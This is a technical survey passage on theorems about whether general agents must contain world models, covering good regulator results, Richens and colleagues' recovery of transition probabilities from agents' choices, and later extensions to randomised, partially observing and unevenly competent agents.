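Wentworth's result requires that the agent plays optimally, that information arrives in two rounds, that storage is costly, and that the games are rich.

If the colleague could check the barometer in the morning, the note could be blank. Brooks made this point when he called the world its own best model, and it holds whenever the evidence remains available. If the observer knew in the evening that the only decision would be about the umbrella, writing "take it" would be enough. The two rounds are therefore essential. They are also realistic, because animals and machines often can't observe the evidence again.

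If storage were unlimited, the observer could photograph the sky and copy out every barometer reading. The colleague could still play optimally, but nobody would have worked out a probability until the morning, if at all. As with spare percepts, the extra information does no harm, and limits on storage only explain why an agent would discard it. The claim that flexible agents must keep enough information doesn't depend on those limits.

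Costly storage and exact optimality also fit together badly. In the theorem, the agent first secures perfect play and only then saves as much memory as it can. An agent that really had to economise would accept slightly worse play in return for a smaller memory. To see how much worse, suppose that the ticket pays 1 if it rains and that its price is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability of rain given the evening's observations, and let $\hat p$ be the average of $p$ over all evenings with the same note. The lowest average regret the colleague can achieve is then

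$$\tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[(p-\hat p)^2\big].$$

If 60% and 70% are equally common and share a note, the regret is $\tfrac12 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00125$, or an eighth of 1% of the prize. If the observer rounded every forecast to the nearest ten percentage points, the colleague's regret would be no higher than that. An agent must therefore keep tiny differences to be exactly optimal, even though they have almost no effect on how well it does.

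The same formula supports a weaker conclusion that doesn't require exact optimality. If the colleague's average regret is $\epsilon$, it must be possible to estimate $p$ from the notes with a root-mean-square error of at most $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. An agent that faces such varied bets all the time therefore still needs nearly correct probabilities to play nearly optimally. But if only one decision in a thousand is a bet of this kind, an agent that keeps no forecast loses at most 0.000125 per decision.

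How much an agent must store therefore depends on how varied the games are. The three in the table have thresholds of 30%, 50% and 65%, so four notes are enough to play them all perfectly. Forecasts of 70% and 99% can share a note because both are above the highest threshold. A commenter on the post doubts that the tasks used to train a neural network would separate every pair of posteriors. The commenter expects the network to store the information that has affected its performance so far, and to store more about the world as training makes more of it relevant.

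### Results with weaker assumptions

Wentworth also showed that, even with a single game, the simplest regulator that maximises expected payoff acts on the posterior alone. But he wasn't sure whether this was also true of regulators that minimise entropy, because the best response to one observation may then depend on the responses to others. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proved that it is. A regulator that chooses at random between two actions mixes their outcome distributions, and the entropy of a mixture is at least the average of the entropies of its parts. So the regulator would do at least as well by always choosing a particular one of the two actions. The proof allows for random outcomes and for a regulator that sees only part of the system. Harwood emphasises that the theorem describes the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. The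 regulator can still take the same action for every posterior, as with the golf putter.

Another theorem, which Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004, requires no optimality at all. As *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) explains, it limits how much a controller can reduce the entropy of its environment:

$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(W;A).$$

Here $\Delta H$ is the reduction achieved, $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the most any controller could achieve without information about the initial state, and $I(W;A)$ is the information the controller's action carries about that state. Earplugs reduce noise blindly, but noise-cancelling headphones can do better because they detect the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

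The information doesn't always help much. In one of the post's examples, a computer picks a string of five binary digits at random, and a player tries to guess it. If the player guesses correctly, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string. A player who knows nothing can reduce the output's entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. Knowing two digits reduces it only to about 4.6, while knowing all five reduces it to zero. The theorem gives the minimum information needed for a given level of success, but it doesn't require that information to form an accurate model of the world.

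Ruffini counts a regulator as having a model of the world if knowing the regulator's program would shorten the shortest possible description of the world. If we assume that short programs are more likely than long ones, then the more a regulator simplifies the world's output, the more likely it is to share substantial information with the world. This definition applies to almost any system, but it doesn't specify which facts about the world the regulator contains.

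### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves that every good regulator has a model, but it changes what having a model means. A good regulator here is an agent that, from at least one starting point, keeps itself and its environment within a chosen set of good states forever. It has a model in the sense that an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them correctly.

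Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when its heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. A thermostat turns the heater on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and otherwise leaves it alone. If the room starts at 19 degrees with the heater on, the temperature stays between 19 and 21. At the start of each step, the room is at 19 or 20 degrees if the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 if it is off.

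The observer takes these ranges to be what the thermostat believes. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the temperature is 19 or 20. One step later, the temperature must be 20 or 21. If the sensor detects 21, the heater goes off and the thermostat now believes "20 or 21", which is consistent with the evidence. If the sensor doesn't detect 21, the temperature must be 20, but the thermostat goes back to believing "19 or 20". This belief is less precise than the evidence would justify, but Virgo and colleagues allow agents to forget information. In general, the belief assigned to an internal state is the set of environment states that can occur alongside it while regulation continues.

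The idea grew out of earlier work by some of the same researchers. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) connected control theory's notion of a model with beliefs that an observer ascribes. Virgo and colleagues explain that the earlier result applied only to controllers that could fully observe the system they controlled, while the new result also covers agents that see only part of their environment.

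This is a much weaker sense of "model" than Wentworth's. The observer decides what counts as the agent, what its goal is, and which environment its beliefs are about. The beliefs may also be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer must ascribe the same belief to it whatever the door does. By contrast, a detective's beliefs change substantially with the evidence as she eliminates suspects one by one. Virgo and colleagues accept both cases, so they reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model.

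The theorem applies to every successful regulator, including those with a single fixed goal, so it gives no reason to expect a flexible agent to have a more accurate model than an inflexible one. The observer also needs to know how the environment works before ascribing beliefs about it to the regulator. Richens and colleagues instead start with an agent that can achieve many goals and use its choices to work out transition probabilities that the observer didn't know.

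## Can a world model be read off from the behaviour of an agent with many goals?

When a competent agent chooses between two courses of action, its choice is evidence about how likely each is to work. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a maintenance robot that must either repair a broken machine or find an engineer. If we know that the robot usually does well and we see it head for the machine, we can infer that attempting a repair isn't much less likely to succeed than looking for an engineer. A single choice gives only this rough comparison, but Richens and colleagues prove that enough choices of the right kind reveal every transition probability in the environment, to within a known error.

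### The environment, the goals and the agent

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The transition probabilities never change. The agent can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions, which rules out death, breakage and anything else irreversible.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step, or eventually. A *sequential* goal requires the agent to achieve several of these subgoals in order. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger. This goal has three subgoals, so its depth is three. If the order of the rooms doesn't matter, the robot has an *either-or* goal, which it can achieve by completing either of two sequences. The depth of an either-or goal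 is the depth of its longest sequence.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's policy gives one definite action for each history and goal, and that its failure rate is at most $\delta$ on every goal of depth $n$ or less. They assume nothing else about how the agent works, how it was trained or whether its preferences are rational.

Their main theorem states that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

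$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

### How the proof works

Suppose a robot is standing at a door that sticks, and each push gets it through with probability 0.3. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times, coming back after each success, and ending up with either at most $k$ successes or more than $k$. The robot must commit to one of these outcomes with its first move, by pushing the door for "at most $k$" or beeping for "more than $k$". A push made to commit doesn't count as one of the ten.

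The robot can't influence how many pushes succeed, so it does best to back the likelier result:

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ | Chance of more than $k$ | Best opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Beep |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Beep |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Push |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Push |

An optimal robot switches between $k=2$ and $k=3$, which it would do only if the chance of getting through were between about 0.26 and 0.36. The observer has therefore learned roughly how the door behaves without touching it or watching any tries. The observer's estimate is the first $k$ at which the robot chooses "at most", divided by the number of tries, which here gives 0.3. With 100 tries, a switch between 29 and 30 would narrow the range for the chance to 0.296–0.306, and the observer could find that switch in at most seven questions by halving the remaining values of $k$ each time. The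 threshold $k$ plays the same role as the ticket price in Wentworth's games.

A less competent robot may switch in a different place, but its failure rate limits how far off it can be. If it backed "at most 2", it would succeed with probability 0.38 instead of 0.62, which is 62% as often as the optimal robot. A robot with a failure rate below 38% can't make that mistake or the opposite one at $k=3$, so it must switch where the optimal robot does. A robot with a failure rate of 50% can give either answer at $k=2$ and $k=3$, but it must still answer correctly at $k=1$ and $k=4$, so the observer's estimate is 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

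For $N$ tries, the average number of successes is $NP$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{NP(1-P)}$. A standard inequality (a one-sided version of Chebyshev's) shows that the switch must come within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the average. Dividing by $N$ gives an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{P(1-P)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

The theorem is stated in terms of a goal's depth $n$, which is its number of subgoals, rather than the number of tries $N$. Each try takes two subgoals, one for being at the door and pushing and one for the result, and the opening move adds one more, so $n = 2N+1$. Ten tries, for example, make a goal of depth 21. Substituting $N=(n-1)/2$ gives the formula in the theorem.

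### What the bound guarantees

For $P=0.3$, the largest possible errors are:

| Tries | Depth $n$ | $\delta=0$ | $\delta=0.25$ | $\delta=0.5$ | $\delta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.167 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.053 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

At depth 21 with a failure rate of a half, the guarantee is of little use, because someone who guessed 0.5 without consulting the robot would be wrong by only 0.2. But the bound is loose, and with ten tries and the same failure rate the actual error is never more than 0.1. Richens and colleagues also show that for nearly optimal agents the error shrinks almost in proportion to $1/n$, much faster than in the general formula.

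An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent has the same error bound with 1,000 tries as the best agent has with 100. Richens and colleagues conclude that for any failure rate below 1, an observer can recover a model as accurate as desired if the agent can handle deep enough goals.

However, an agent's failure rate is hard to keep steady as goals get deeper. Suppose that the robot always backs the right result but has a 1% chance of getting permanently stuck after each try. With ten tries, it succeeds about 90% as often as the best robot would. This falls to 37% with 100 tries and less than 0.005% with 1,000. The theorem's error bound for this robot is tightest at about 100 tries, where it is 0.076, and gets worse after that. The robot's opening moves would still reveal the probability precisely, but the theorem could no longer guarantee that precision.

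The theorem also allows agents to be ignorant of rare events. With ten tries, an optimal robot bets on no successes whenever the chance of success on each try is below 6.7%, so it makes the same choices whether that chance is 5% or zero. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions.

### Goals that end at the next step

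An agent that cares only about the next state doesn't need to know any probabilities. If the robot can push or pull the door and wants to be through it on the next move, it only has to know which action is more likely to work. An observer who sees it push can't tell whether pushing works 90% of the time and pulling 80%, or pushing 2% and pulling 1%.

Richens and colleagues' second theorem shows that even if an agent is optimal for every goal about the next state, its policy puts no limit on any transition probability. The proof considers environments in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, whether the probability of a particular transition is 0, 1 or anything in between.

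They conclude that no procedure could even partially determine the transition probabilities from such a policy. This is slightly too strong, because the robot's choice excludes some combinations of probabilities. If the robot pushes, then pushing can't work 20% of the time while pulling works 90%, although either number is possible on its own.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment when the agent maximises a single reward over time. If an observer initially considers all possible environments equally likely, learning the optimal policy provides $\log_2 m$ bits of information about the environment for each state, where $m$ is the number of actions. This is because almost every environment has exactly one best action in each state, and by symmetry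 each action is equally likely to be the best.

Specifying a policy for 20 states and five actions takes about 46 bits. The policy of an agent with one fixed goal therefore reveals something about its world, but it is a finite list of choices and can't specify probabilities to unlimited precision. An agent that can handle ever deeper goals makes more choices, so an observer can keep improving their estimates of those probabilities.

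### An agent that breaks the rules

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, which gave them an average of 5 to 100 observations of each action in each state.

The observer used simpler goals than those in the proof and asked the agent to choose between runs of successes and runs of failures. If an action works 30% of the time, for example, a good agent will choose two successes in a row (9% probability) over ten failures in a row (2.8%), but ten failures over three successes (2.7%). The observer's formula converts this switch into an estimated success rate of 28%.

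The average error in the recovered probabilities depended on both the agent's experience and the depth of the goals:

| Steps of experience | Depth up to 10 | Depth up to 50 | Depth up to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped at first but made almost no difference beyond a depth of about 50. The remaining error probably comes from the agent. If it acts as though an action works 40% of the time when it really works 30% of the time, deeper goals can only bring the observer's estimate closer to 40%.

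At every level of training, the agent failed completely at some goals, so its worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The observer could still recover a fairly accurate model, because an agent can fail at a goal even when its beliefs are nearly right. Suppose an agent thinks an action works 53% of the time when the truth is 45%. It will bet on 50 successes in a row rather than 43 failures in a row, and will succeed less than a millionth as often as an agent that made the other choice. Average performance was a better guide to the quality of the model. Agents that could pursue deeper goals with an average failure rate of no more than 4% had more accurate models, and the error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

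The agents in the experiment learned explicit transition models and planned with them, though the observer saw only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover a model an agent already has, but not that an agent trained without one would acquire it. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) addresses this gap by extracting a model from an agent with model-free training on just four goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act at random, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies an agent's model one transition at a time.

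### What "containing" a model amounts to

*General agents need world models*, the poster for a conference paper by Richens, Abel and colleagues, summarises the result as "Agents = World models". This is true of the information each contains. Given a perfect transition model and unlimited computing power, one can work out the best policy for any goal, and given a good enough policy for the right goals, one can work out the transition model. But the agent need not do either calculation. Even a table of the robot's opening moves would contain enough information to work out the door's probability.

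Building a separate policy for each goal doesn't avoid the theorem either. Ten controllers, one for each $k$ from 0 to 9, could each have a single fixed opening move. If the first three beep and the other seven push, the set as a whole contains something like a probability, although no single controller does. The theorem is about the whole set of responses, so it doesn't assume that one internal picture serves every goal. It is therefore more general than the results on perception, but it doesn't show what any one picture is like. Hoffman could accept it and still hold that the agent's percepts at any given moment are an interface.

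The observer needs only the agent's behaviour, so the method works even if a company keeps the inside of its system secret. But the method can underestimate what an agent knows. A robot with an accurate model but a faulty planner may choose badly, and examining its internal states might then reveal knowledge that didn't show in its choices.

A more serious objection, from Harwood and colleagues, is that the class of goals is unnatural and that succeeding at them is equivalent to modelling the individual transition probabilities. In the example, the robot has to bet on how often a door will open, so it is not surprising that a successful robot's bets reveal that frequency. Richens and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the proof uses only a small set of simple goals for each probability and that many other sets would probably work.

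It is less clear whether ordinary goals would be enough. A robot that only wants to get through the door, with no time limit, should keep pushing whether the chance is 0.3 or 0.6. The difference matters when the robot has a deadline or must choose between the door and a longer route. Everyday goals therefore reveal a probability only if they include trade-offs that depend on it. The theorem's goals are designed to include such trade-offs for every transition in the environment, so they satisfy the premise that an agent's goals together depend on everything that matters.

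### Brooks and intelligence without representation

Brooks supported the case against internal models by building mobile robots from layers of simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, which connected sensors to motors without a central map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that model-free systems have since become capable across a wide range of tasks, and they name several that control robots, but they conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents.

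The theorem allows for agents with no explicit model, and Harwood and colleagues note that Brooks's argument permits implicit ones. But the theorem weakens one motive for following Brooks, the hope of avoiding the difficult task of learning how a complicated world behaves. If a policy contains accurate transition probabilities, its training must have supplied that information somehow, so an engineer who leaves out the explicit model still has to get the same facts into the agent.

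However, the agent needs those facts in advance only if it can't investigate before committing, as in Wentworth's games. The robot in the example has to make its opening move before its first counted push. If it could try the door 100 times before choosing, it could do well without knowing anything at the start, and we could infer a good method of learning from its policy, but not a fact about the door. Richens and colleagues say that agents will have to learn as they go when learning a good model beforehand isn't feasible.

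Richens and colleagues also suggest that the theorem could explain how abilities such as planning and imagination evolved. Other theories attribute these abilities to particular pressures, such as uncertain food supplies or complex social lives. Richens and colleagues think that simple navigation tasks might have been enough if animals had to succeed at the first attempt, perhaps because failure was deadly. This is speculative, because the theorem's environments contain no deadly states (the agent must always be able to return) and the theorem doesn't show that animals often faced goals of the required kind.

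### Savage and beliefs inferred from choices

Decision theorists had been inferring beliefs from choices for decades. The best-known result is in the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy certain consistency axioms, the agent behaves as if it assigned probabilities to states of the world and values to outcomes, and chose the act with the highest expected value. Results of this kind are called representation theorems.

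An agent can satisfy Savage's axioms and still be badly wrong about the world. Suppose a robot consistently acts as if the sticking door opened 80% of the time. If it has to choose between at most five successes in ten tries and more than five, it chooses more than five, which has only a 5% chance of happening. It succeeds about a twentieth as often as the best robot, so its failure rate is at least 95%. Savage's theorem assumes consistency, so the beliefs it yields may be false, whereas Richens and colleagues can recover facts about the actual environment because they assume success in it. An observer can also measure success directly, and many current AI systems don't satisfy Savage's axioms.

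Philosophers disagree about whether Savage's probabilities are the agent's real beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cites *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011) among the works pointing out that an agent's preferences could satisfy the axioms yet have little to do with what it believes and wants. The encyclopedia's own view is that real beliefs and desires still seem the best explanation of such preferences. Richens and colleagues don't have to settle this, because their theorem attributes no beliefs to the agent.

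A variant of the result comes closer to Savage. If an agent performs well according to its own world model, whether or not that model is correct, the same procedure recovers that model with the same error bound. For the robot that overestimates the door, the procedure would recover a probability of about 0.8. This version requires less than Savage's, since the agent doesn't have to rank every possible act and can be an imperfect planner. But it assumes that the agent has a world model, so it can't show that the agent needs one.

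## Does the result hold for agents that see little, act at random or are good at only some goals?

Richens and colleagues' theorem covers agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances, see the full state of their environment, and come close enough to the best possible performance on every goal up to a given depth. Few real agents meet all three conditions. Several papers from 2026 drop them one at a time.

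### Acting at random

A robot that tosses a coin for each opening move shows why randomness could matter. In the betting game with the sticking door, it backs the likelier result half the time, so it wins half its games whatever the door is like. The best robot wins at most all of its games, so the coin-tosser's failure rate relative to the best robot is never above one half, even though its choices contain no information about the door.

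Santiago Cifuentes's *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* proves that this is the worst case. If an agent's failure rate $\delta$ is below one half on every goal, an observer can still recover each transition probability by checking which opening move the agent makes more often. The agent must choose the better bet more than half the time whenever that bet's chance of success exceeds $\frac{1}{2(1-\delta)}$.

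With a failure rate of 25%, this threshold is about 67%. Suppose such a robot must bet on either at most three successes in ten tries, which has a 65% chance, or more than three. It may back the better bet as little as 46% of the time. If the cut-off is four, the better bet has an 85% chance, and the robot must back it at least 70% of the time. A robot with the same failure rate that never randomises must back the better bet in both cases. Random choices therefore make the observer's estimate less accurate. For a door that opens 30% of the time and goals with 100 tries, the largest possible error rises from 0.053 to 0.085, though it still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of tries.

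Cifuentes compares this to testing whether a number is prime. A fast randomised test relies on well-known facts about remainders, while the efficient method that uses no randomness needs deeper algebra. Randomness can replace some understanding, but a capable agent must still learn something about its environment.

The same paper also simplifies the goals. "At most three successes in ten tries, or more than three" stands for a choice among 1,024 sequences of successes and failures. Cifuentes proves that goals with only two sequences are enough, such as "two successes in a row or ten failures in a row". Richens and colleagues had used such goals in their experiment without proving that they work in general. With these goals, the error for agents that don't randomise shrinks faster, in proportion to $\log N/N$.

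Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows random choices, and replaces the limit on every goal's failure rate with a limit on the average. The proof treats each goal as a bet between two results, exactly one of which will happen. Let $w$ be the probability that the agent backs the less likely result, and let $m$ be the distance between either result's probability and one half. The agent's proportional regret on that goal is then at least

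$$w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

If the likelier result has an 85% chance, then $m=0.35$, and backing the wrong result one time in ten loses 8% of the attainable success. If it has a 65% chance, the same error rate loses less than 5%. So an agent with low average regret can seldom be wrong about clear bets, though it may be wrong about close ones. To estimate a transition probability, the observer adds up how often the agent backs "more than $k$" over all values of $k$. For the best robot at the sticking door, this sum is three, which is also the expected number of successes in ten tries.

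If we count a bet as clear when one side has at least a 75% chance, the error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over all transitions, is at most about

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt N} + 1.5\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret. Deeper goals reduce only the first term. An agent that fails at a twentieth of its goals might know nothing about a twentieth of the transitions, and asking it about deeper goals won't change that.

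In a large world, an agent that knows nothing can also have low average regret. In a world with 20 states, the probabilities of the 20 possible next states add up to 1, so they average 0.05. Suppose a robot always bets that a transition will happen "at most $k$" times, whatever the transition and $k$ are. It is wrong only when $k$ is below the expected number of successes, so its average regret is about 5%. With 1,000 states, it would be about 0.1%. Nayebi's theorem still holds, because guessing that every probability is zero also gives an average error of 0.05 or 0.001. But average regret is impressive only if it is well below one divided by the number of states.

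### Seeing only part of the world

Suppose the door opens onto one of two rooms that look identical, and both lead straight back to the door. The robot observes the same things whether it enters the first room 30% or 70% of the time. More generally, when an agent can't see the state, its chance of success is an average over the states it might be in, and different hidden dynamics can produce the same averages.

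Cifuentes nevertheless proves that the observer's estimate is as good when the agent has partial sight as when it has full sight, provided the goals refer to the true states. A goal might be to enter the first room at most three times in ten pushes, or more than three. Because there is no time limit, a robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door ten times. Its only important decision is its first move. To choose well, it has to pick the more likely of the two results, but it doesn't need to find out afterward whether it succeeded.

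This keeps the theorem true by assuming that the agent succeeds at goals whose completion it could never check. A robot could get the necessary knowledge only from something else, such as a training signal computed from the true states. Cifuentes calls the result somewhat counterintuitive and points out that it could fail if goals had time limits, because wandering at random would no longer be good enough. It could also fail if goals referred only to observations, because an agent that always received the same observation could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. The paper leaves open which probabilities an observer could recover in that case.

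Nayebi takes the second route and asks only about results the agent could observe. A *test* is a sequence of actions and a possible outcome, such as pushing twice and hearing a click both times. The agent bets on whether the outcome will occur. As before, low average regret means that it mostly backs the right side of clear bets. But we can't tell from its bets how confident it should be. Suppose a lamp in a closed box is either permanently on or permanently off. The best bet is "on" whether the chance that it is on is 60% or 90%, and for every other test the agent could run on the lamp, the best bet is also the same in both cases.

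The remedy is the one that worked for the rain tickets in Wentworth's games. The agent chooses between betting on the outcome and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, for $K$ evenly spaced chances. The average squared error of the recovered probabilities is then at most

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

With ten lottery tickets, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.067 if the average regret is 0.1%, and at most 0.15 if it is 1%. As the number of tickets grows, this upper limit approaches $\sqrt{2\bar\delta}$, which has the same form as the limit for the rain tickets. The observer has to repeat the procedure for each history and test, so the procedure yields a list of predictions. Recovering a compact rule for updating them requires further assumptions about the environment.

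A third result from Nayebi concerns the agent's memory. Suppose two routes end at doors that look the same, but a push works 80% of the time after the first route and 20% after the second. An agent whose memory is the same after both routes must bet the same way on whether the push will work, or randomise with the same odds. Its regret averaged over the two doors is then at least 37.5%. If such cases make up a tenth of its evaluation, its overall regret is at least 3.75%. An agent with less regret than that must remember something that tells at least some of these histories apart. The theorem covers only histories that differ in which side of a bet is clearly better, so an agent that faces only even-odds bets can have the same memory after a history that gives a 60% chance of success as after one that gives 90%.

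### Not knowing which environment it is in

In these theorems the agent faces one environment. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that may be in any of several environments and isn't told which. Suppose two environments require different actions at the same place for the same goal, and every near-optimal agent is likely to pass through that place. Then an agent that is near-optimal in both environments must arrive there with a different memory in each.

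The theorem gives a minimum for how much the memories must differ, measured by *total variation distance*, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For example, suppose the agent always passes through the place, a wrong action there loses 0.5 units of value, and the agent's total shortfall in each environment is at most 0.05. Then the distance is at least 0.8, ignoring any discount for delay.

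Yamin and colleagues tested the idea in a gridworld where a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and another going down. In half the episodes, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. The agents knew which arm to reach but not whether the controls were swapped. After 5,000 training episodes, repeated with eight random seeds, they had the following success rates:

| Agent | Success rate |
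|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Memory of the last few steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network that sees positions | 75% |
| Recurrent network that sees positions and its own actions | 78% |
| No memory, but told whether controls are swapped | 100% |

An agent without memory could have reached 50% by always pressing the same button at the fork. The lower score reflects a failure of training, which Yamin and colleagues attribute to contradictory feedback about what to do there.

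They then trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. On the first visit to the fork, it did no better than chance for any agent. After agents had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without it.

This clearly illustrates that memory holds what the task requires, but it doesn't strictly test the theorem. The theorem compares the agent with one that knows which environment it is in, and such an agent passes the fork only once. An unlabelled agent can't know on its first visit whether the controls are swapped, so it can't meet the theorem's standard of near-optimality in this gridworld. The theorem applies where an agent can find out which environment it is in before it reaches the critical place.

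A second theorem in the paper shows that one can decode local transition probabilities from an agent's memory if that memory is enough to estimate the value of every action for suitable one-step goals. This follows almost directly, because those values are themselves predictions about the next state. This theorem assumes something about what the memory contains, whereas the other theorems start from how well the agent performs. In the gridworld, a decoder that used the first recurrent network's memory mispredicted 17% of moves from the fork, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common next position.

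### Being good at only some goals

Yikai Lu and colleagues argue in *World Models in Pieces* that agents in large environments will always be competent in some parts and not others, and that we shouldn't ask for a guarantee covering every goal. Completing a purchase on a website, for example, may depend on a single step, such as logging in, while mistakes elsewhere do no harm.

They support this with an impossibility result for agents that don't randomise and whose action depends only on the current state and the goal. Unless such an agent is optimal, no failure rate below 1 can hold for it at every depth. Suppose the agent succeeds at some goal 99% as often as the best possible agent. If it has to achieve that goal repeatedly, returning to the start each time, its relative success after $N$ repetitions is at most $0.99^N$. This falls below one half after 69 repetitions and below 1% after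 459.

The proof assumes that the agent approaches each repetition of a goal as it approached the single goal, but its policy could change with the goal. A shorter argument considers a robot that is told to push a door and later, at the same door, to beep. If the robot has no memory and doesn't randomise, it does the same thing every time it is at the door, so it always fails. A robot that remembers whether it has pushed always succeeds, so the missing memory causes the failure. The impossibility therefore already appears at depth two.

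Richens and colleagues let the policy depend on the whole history, and their betting game requires this because the robot may have to beep at the door first and push it afterwards. The result of Lu and colleagues therefore doesn't rule out the agents in the original theorem or affect the guarantee at any fixed depth. It does add to the doubt, which already arose for the robot that sometimes got stuck, about extending that guarantee to ever deeper goals.

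The constructive part of the paper gives guarantees for one transition at a time. The agent chooses between exactly $r$ successes in $N$ tries and exactly $r+1$. The best agent backs $r+1$ when the transition probability $P$ is above $(r+1)/(N+1)$, so the point at which it switches reveals $P$ to within a narrow range. If the agent's failure rate on these goals is at most $\delta$, with $\delta$ below one half, the error is at most

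$$\frac{1}{2(N+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P).$$

For a door that opens 30% of the time, this compares with the original theorem's limit as follows:

| Failure rate | 100 tries, one transition | 100 tries, original | 1,000 tries, one transition | 1,000 tries, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.027 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 0.115 | 0.053 | 0.106 | 0.017 |

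The new limit is much tighter for agents that are almost perfect on the transition in question, but it can be looser for less reliable agents because its second term doesn't shrink with more tries.

To certify a transition, the examiner must also already know its true probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data, and check that the agent's choices fit it. Lu and colleagues prove that without such a check, an observer can invent a false world in which an agent's failures look like competence. The method therefore tests what an agent knows, but can't reveal facts that the examiner doesn't have.

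The test seems useful as an audit. In a maze with 625 cells, a key and a door were placed at transitions that an agent had passed, and a pen and paper at transitions that it had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When sent for the pen and paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) weakens the premise in a different way. It covers only an agent's *affordances*, the actions that have their intended effect in a given state. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot arm next to the block, but not for one across the room. The agent must do well on most deep goals but may fail badly at a few. If its regret exceeds 0.1 on fewer than 5% of goals of depth 100, a recovered transition probability has at most a 3% chance of being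 wrong by more than about 0.105. At depth 1,000, the chance of an error above 0.03 is less than 0.05%.

These small probabilities depend on the assumption that failing at one goal doesn't make failure at another more likely. That assumption is hard to accept for bets on the same transition. A robot that thinks the sticking door opens 60% of the time, when it actually opens 30% of the time, bets on the wrong result for cut-offs of three, four and five successes.

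Khetarpal and colleagues also show that a partial model can be more useful than a full one. They used a language model to predict the effects of moving blocks on a simulated table. When the search was limited to actions the model classed as possible, it found a way to bring three blocks together after 2.75 simulated attempts on average. When all actions were allowed, it found nothing within its limit of four attempts. The averages come from only four runs.

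An agent with just one goal is the extreme case of uneven competence. Harwood and colleagues put the information in such an agent's policy at about 46 bits for a world with 20 states and five actions. The figure is the same for every reward that differs between at least two states, and whether the agent adds up its rewards over a fixed period, discounts later ones or maximises the long-run average. A transition model of that world contains 1,900 independent probabilities, so the policy supplies about one bit for every 41 of them. The optimal policy for a second reward could add at most another 46 bits, and would add little if it mostly required the same actions. The calculation covers only optimal agents that see everything, have no memory and don't randomise.

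### Distinctions that no goal tests

The table compares the results, with $N$ for the number of tries and $\delta$ for the failure rate or regret that each theorem allows:

| Result | Assumptions | What follows | Error or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | No randomness, full sight, failure rate at most $\delta$ on every goal up to a given depth | All transition probabilities | Order $1/\sqrt N$ |
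| Cifuentes, random choices | $\delta$ below 1/2; partial sight allowed if goals refer to true states | All transition probabilities | Order $1/\sqrt N$ |
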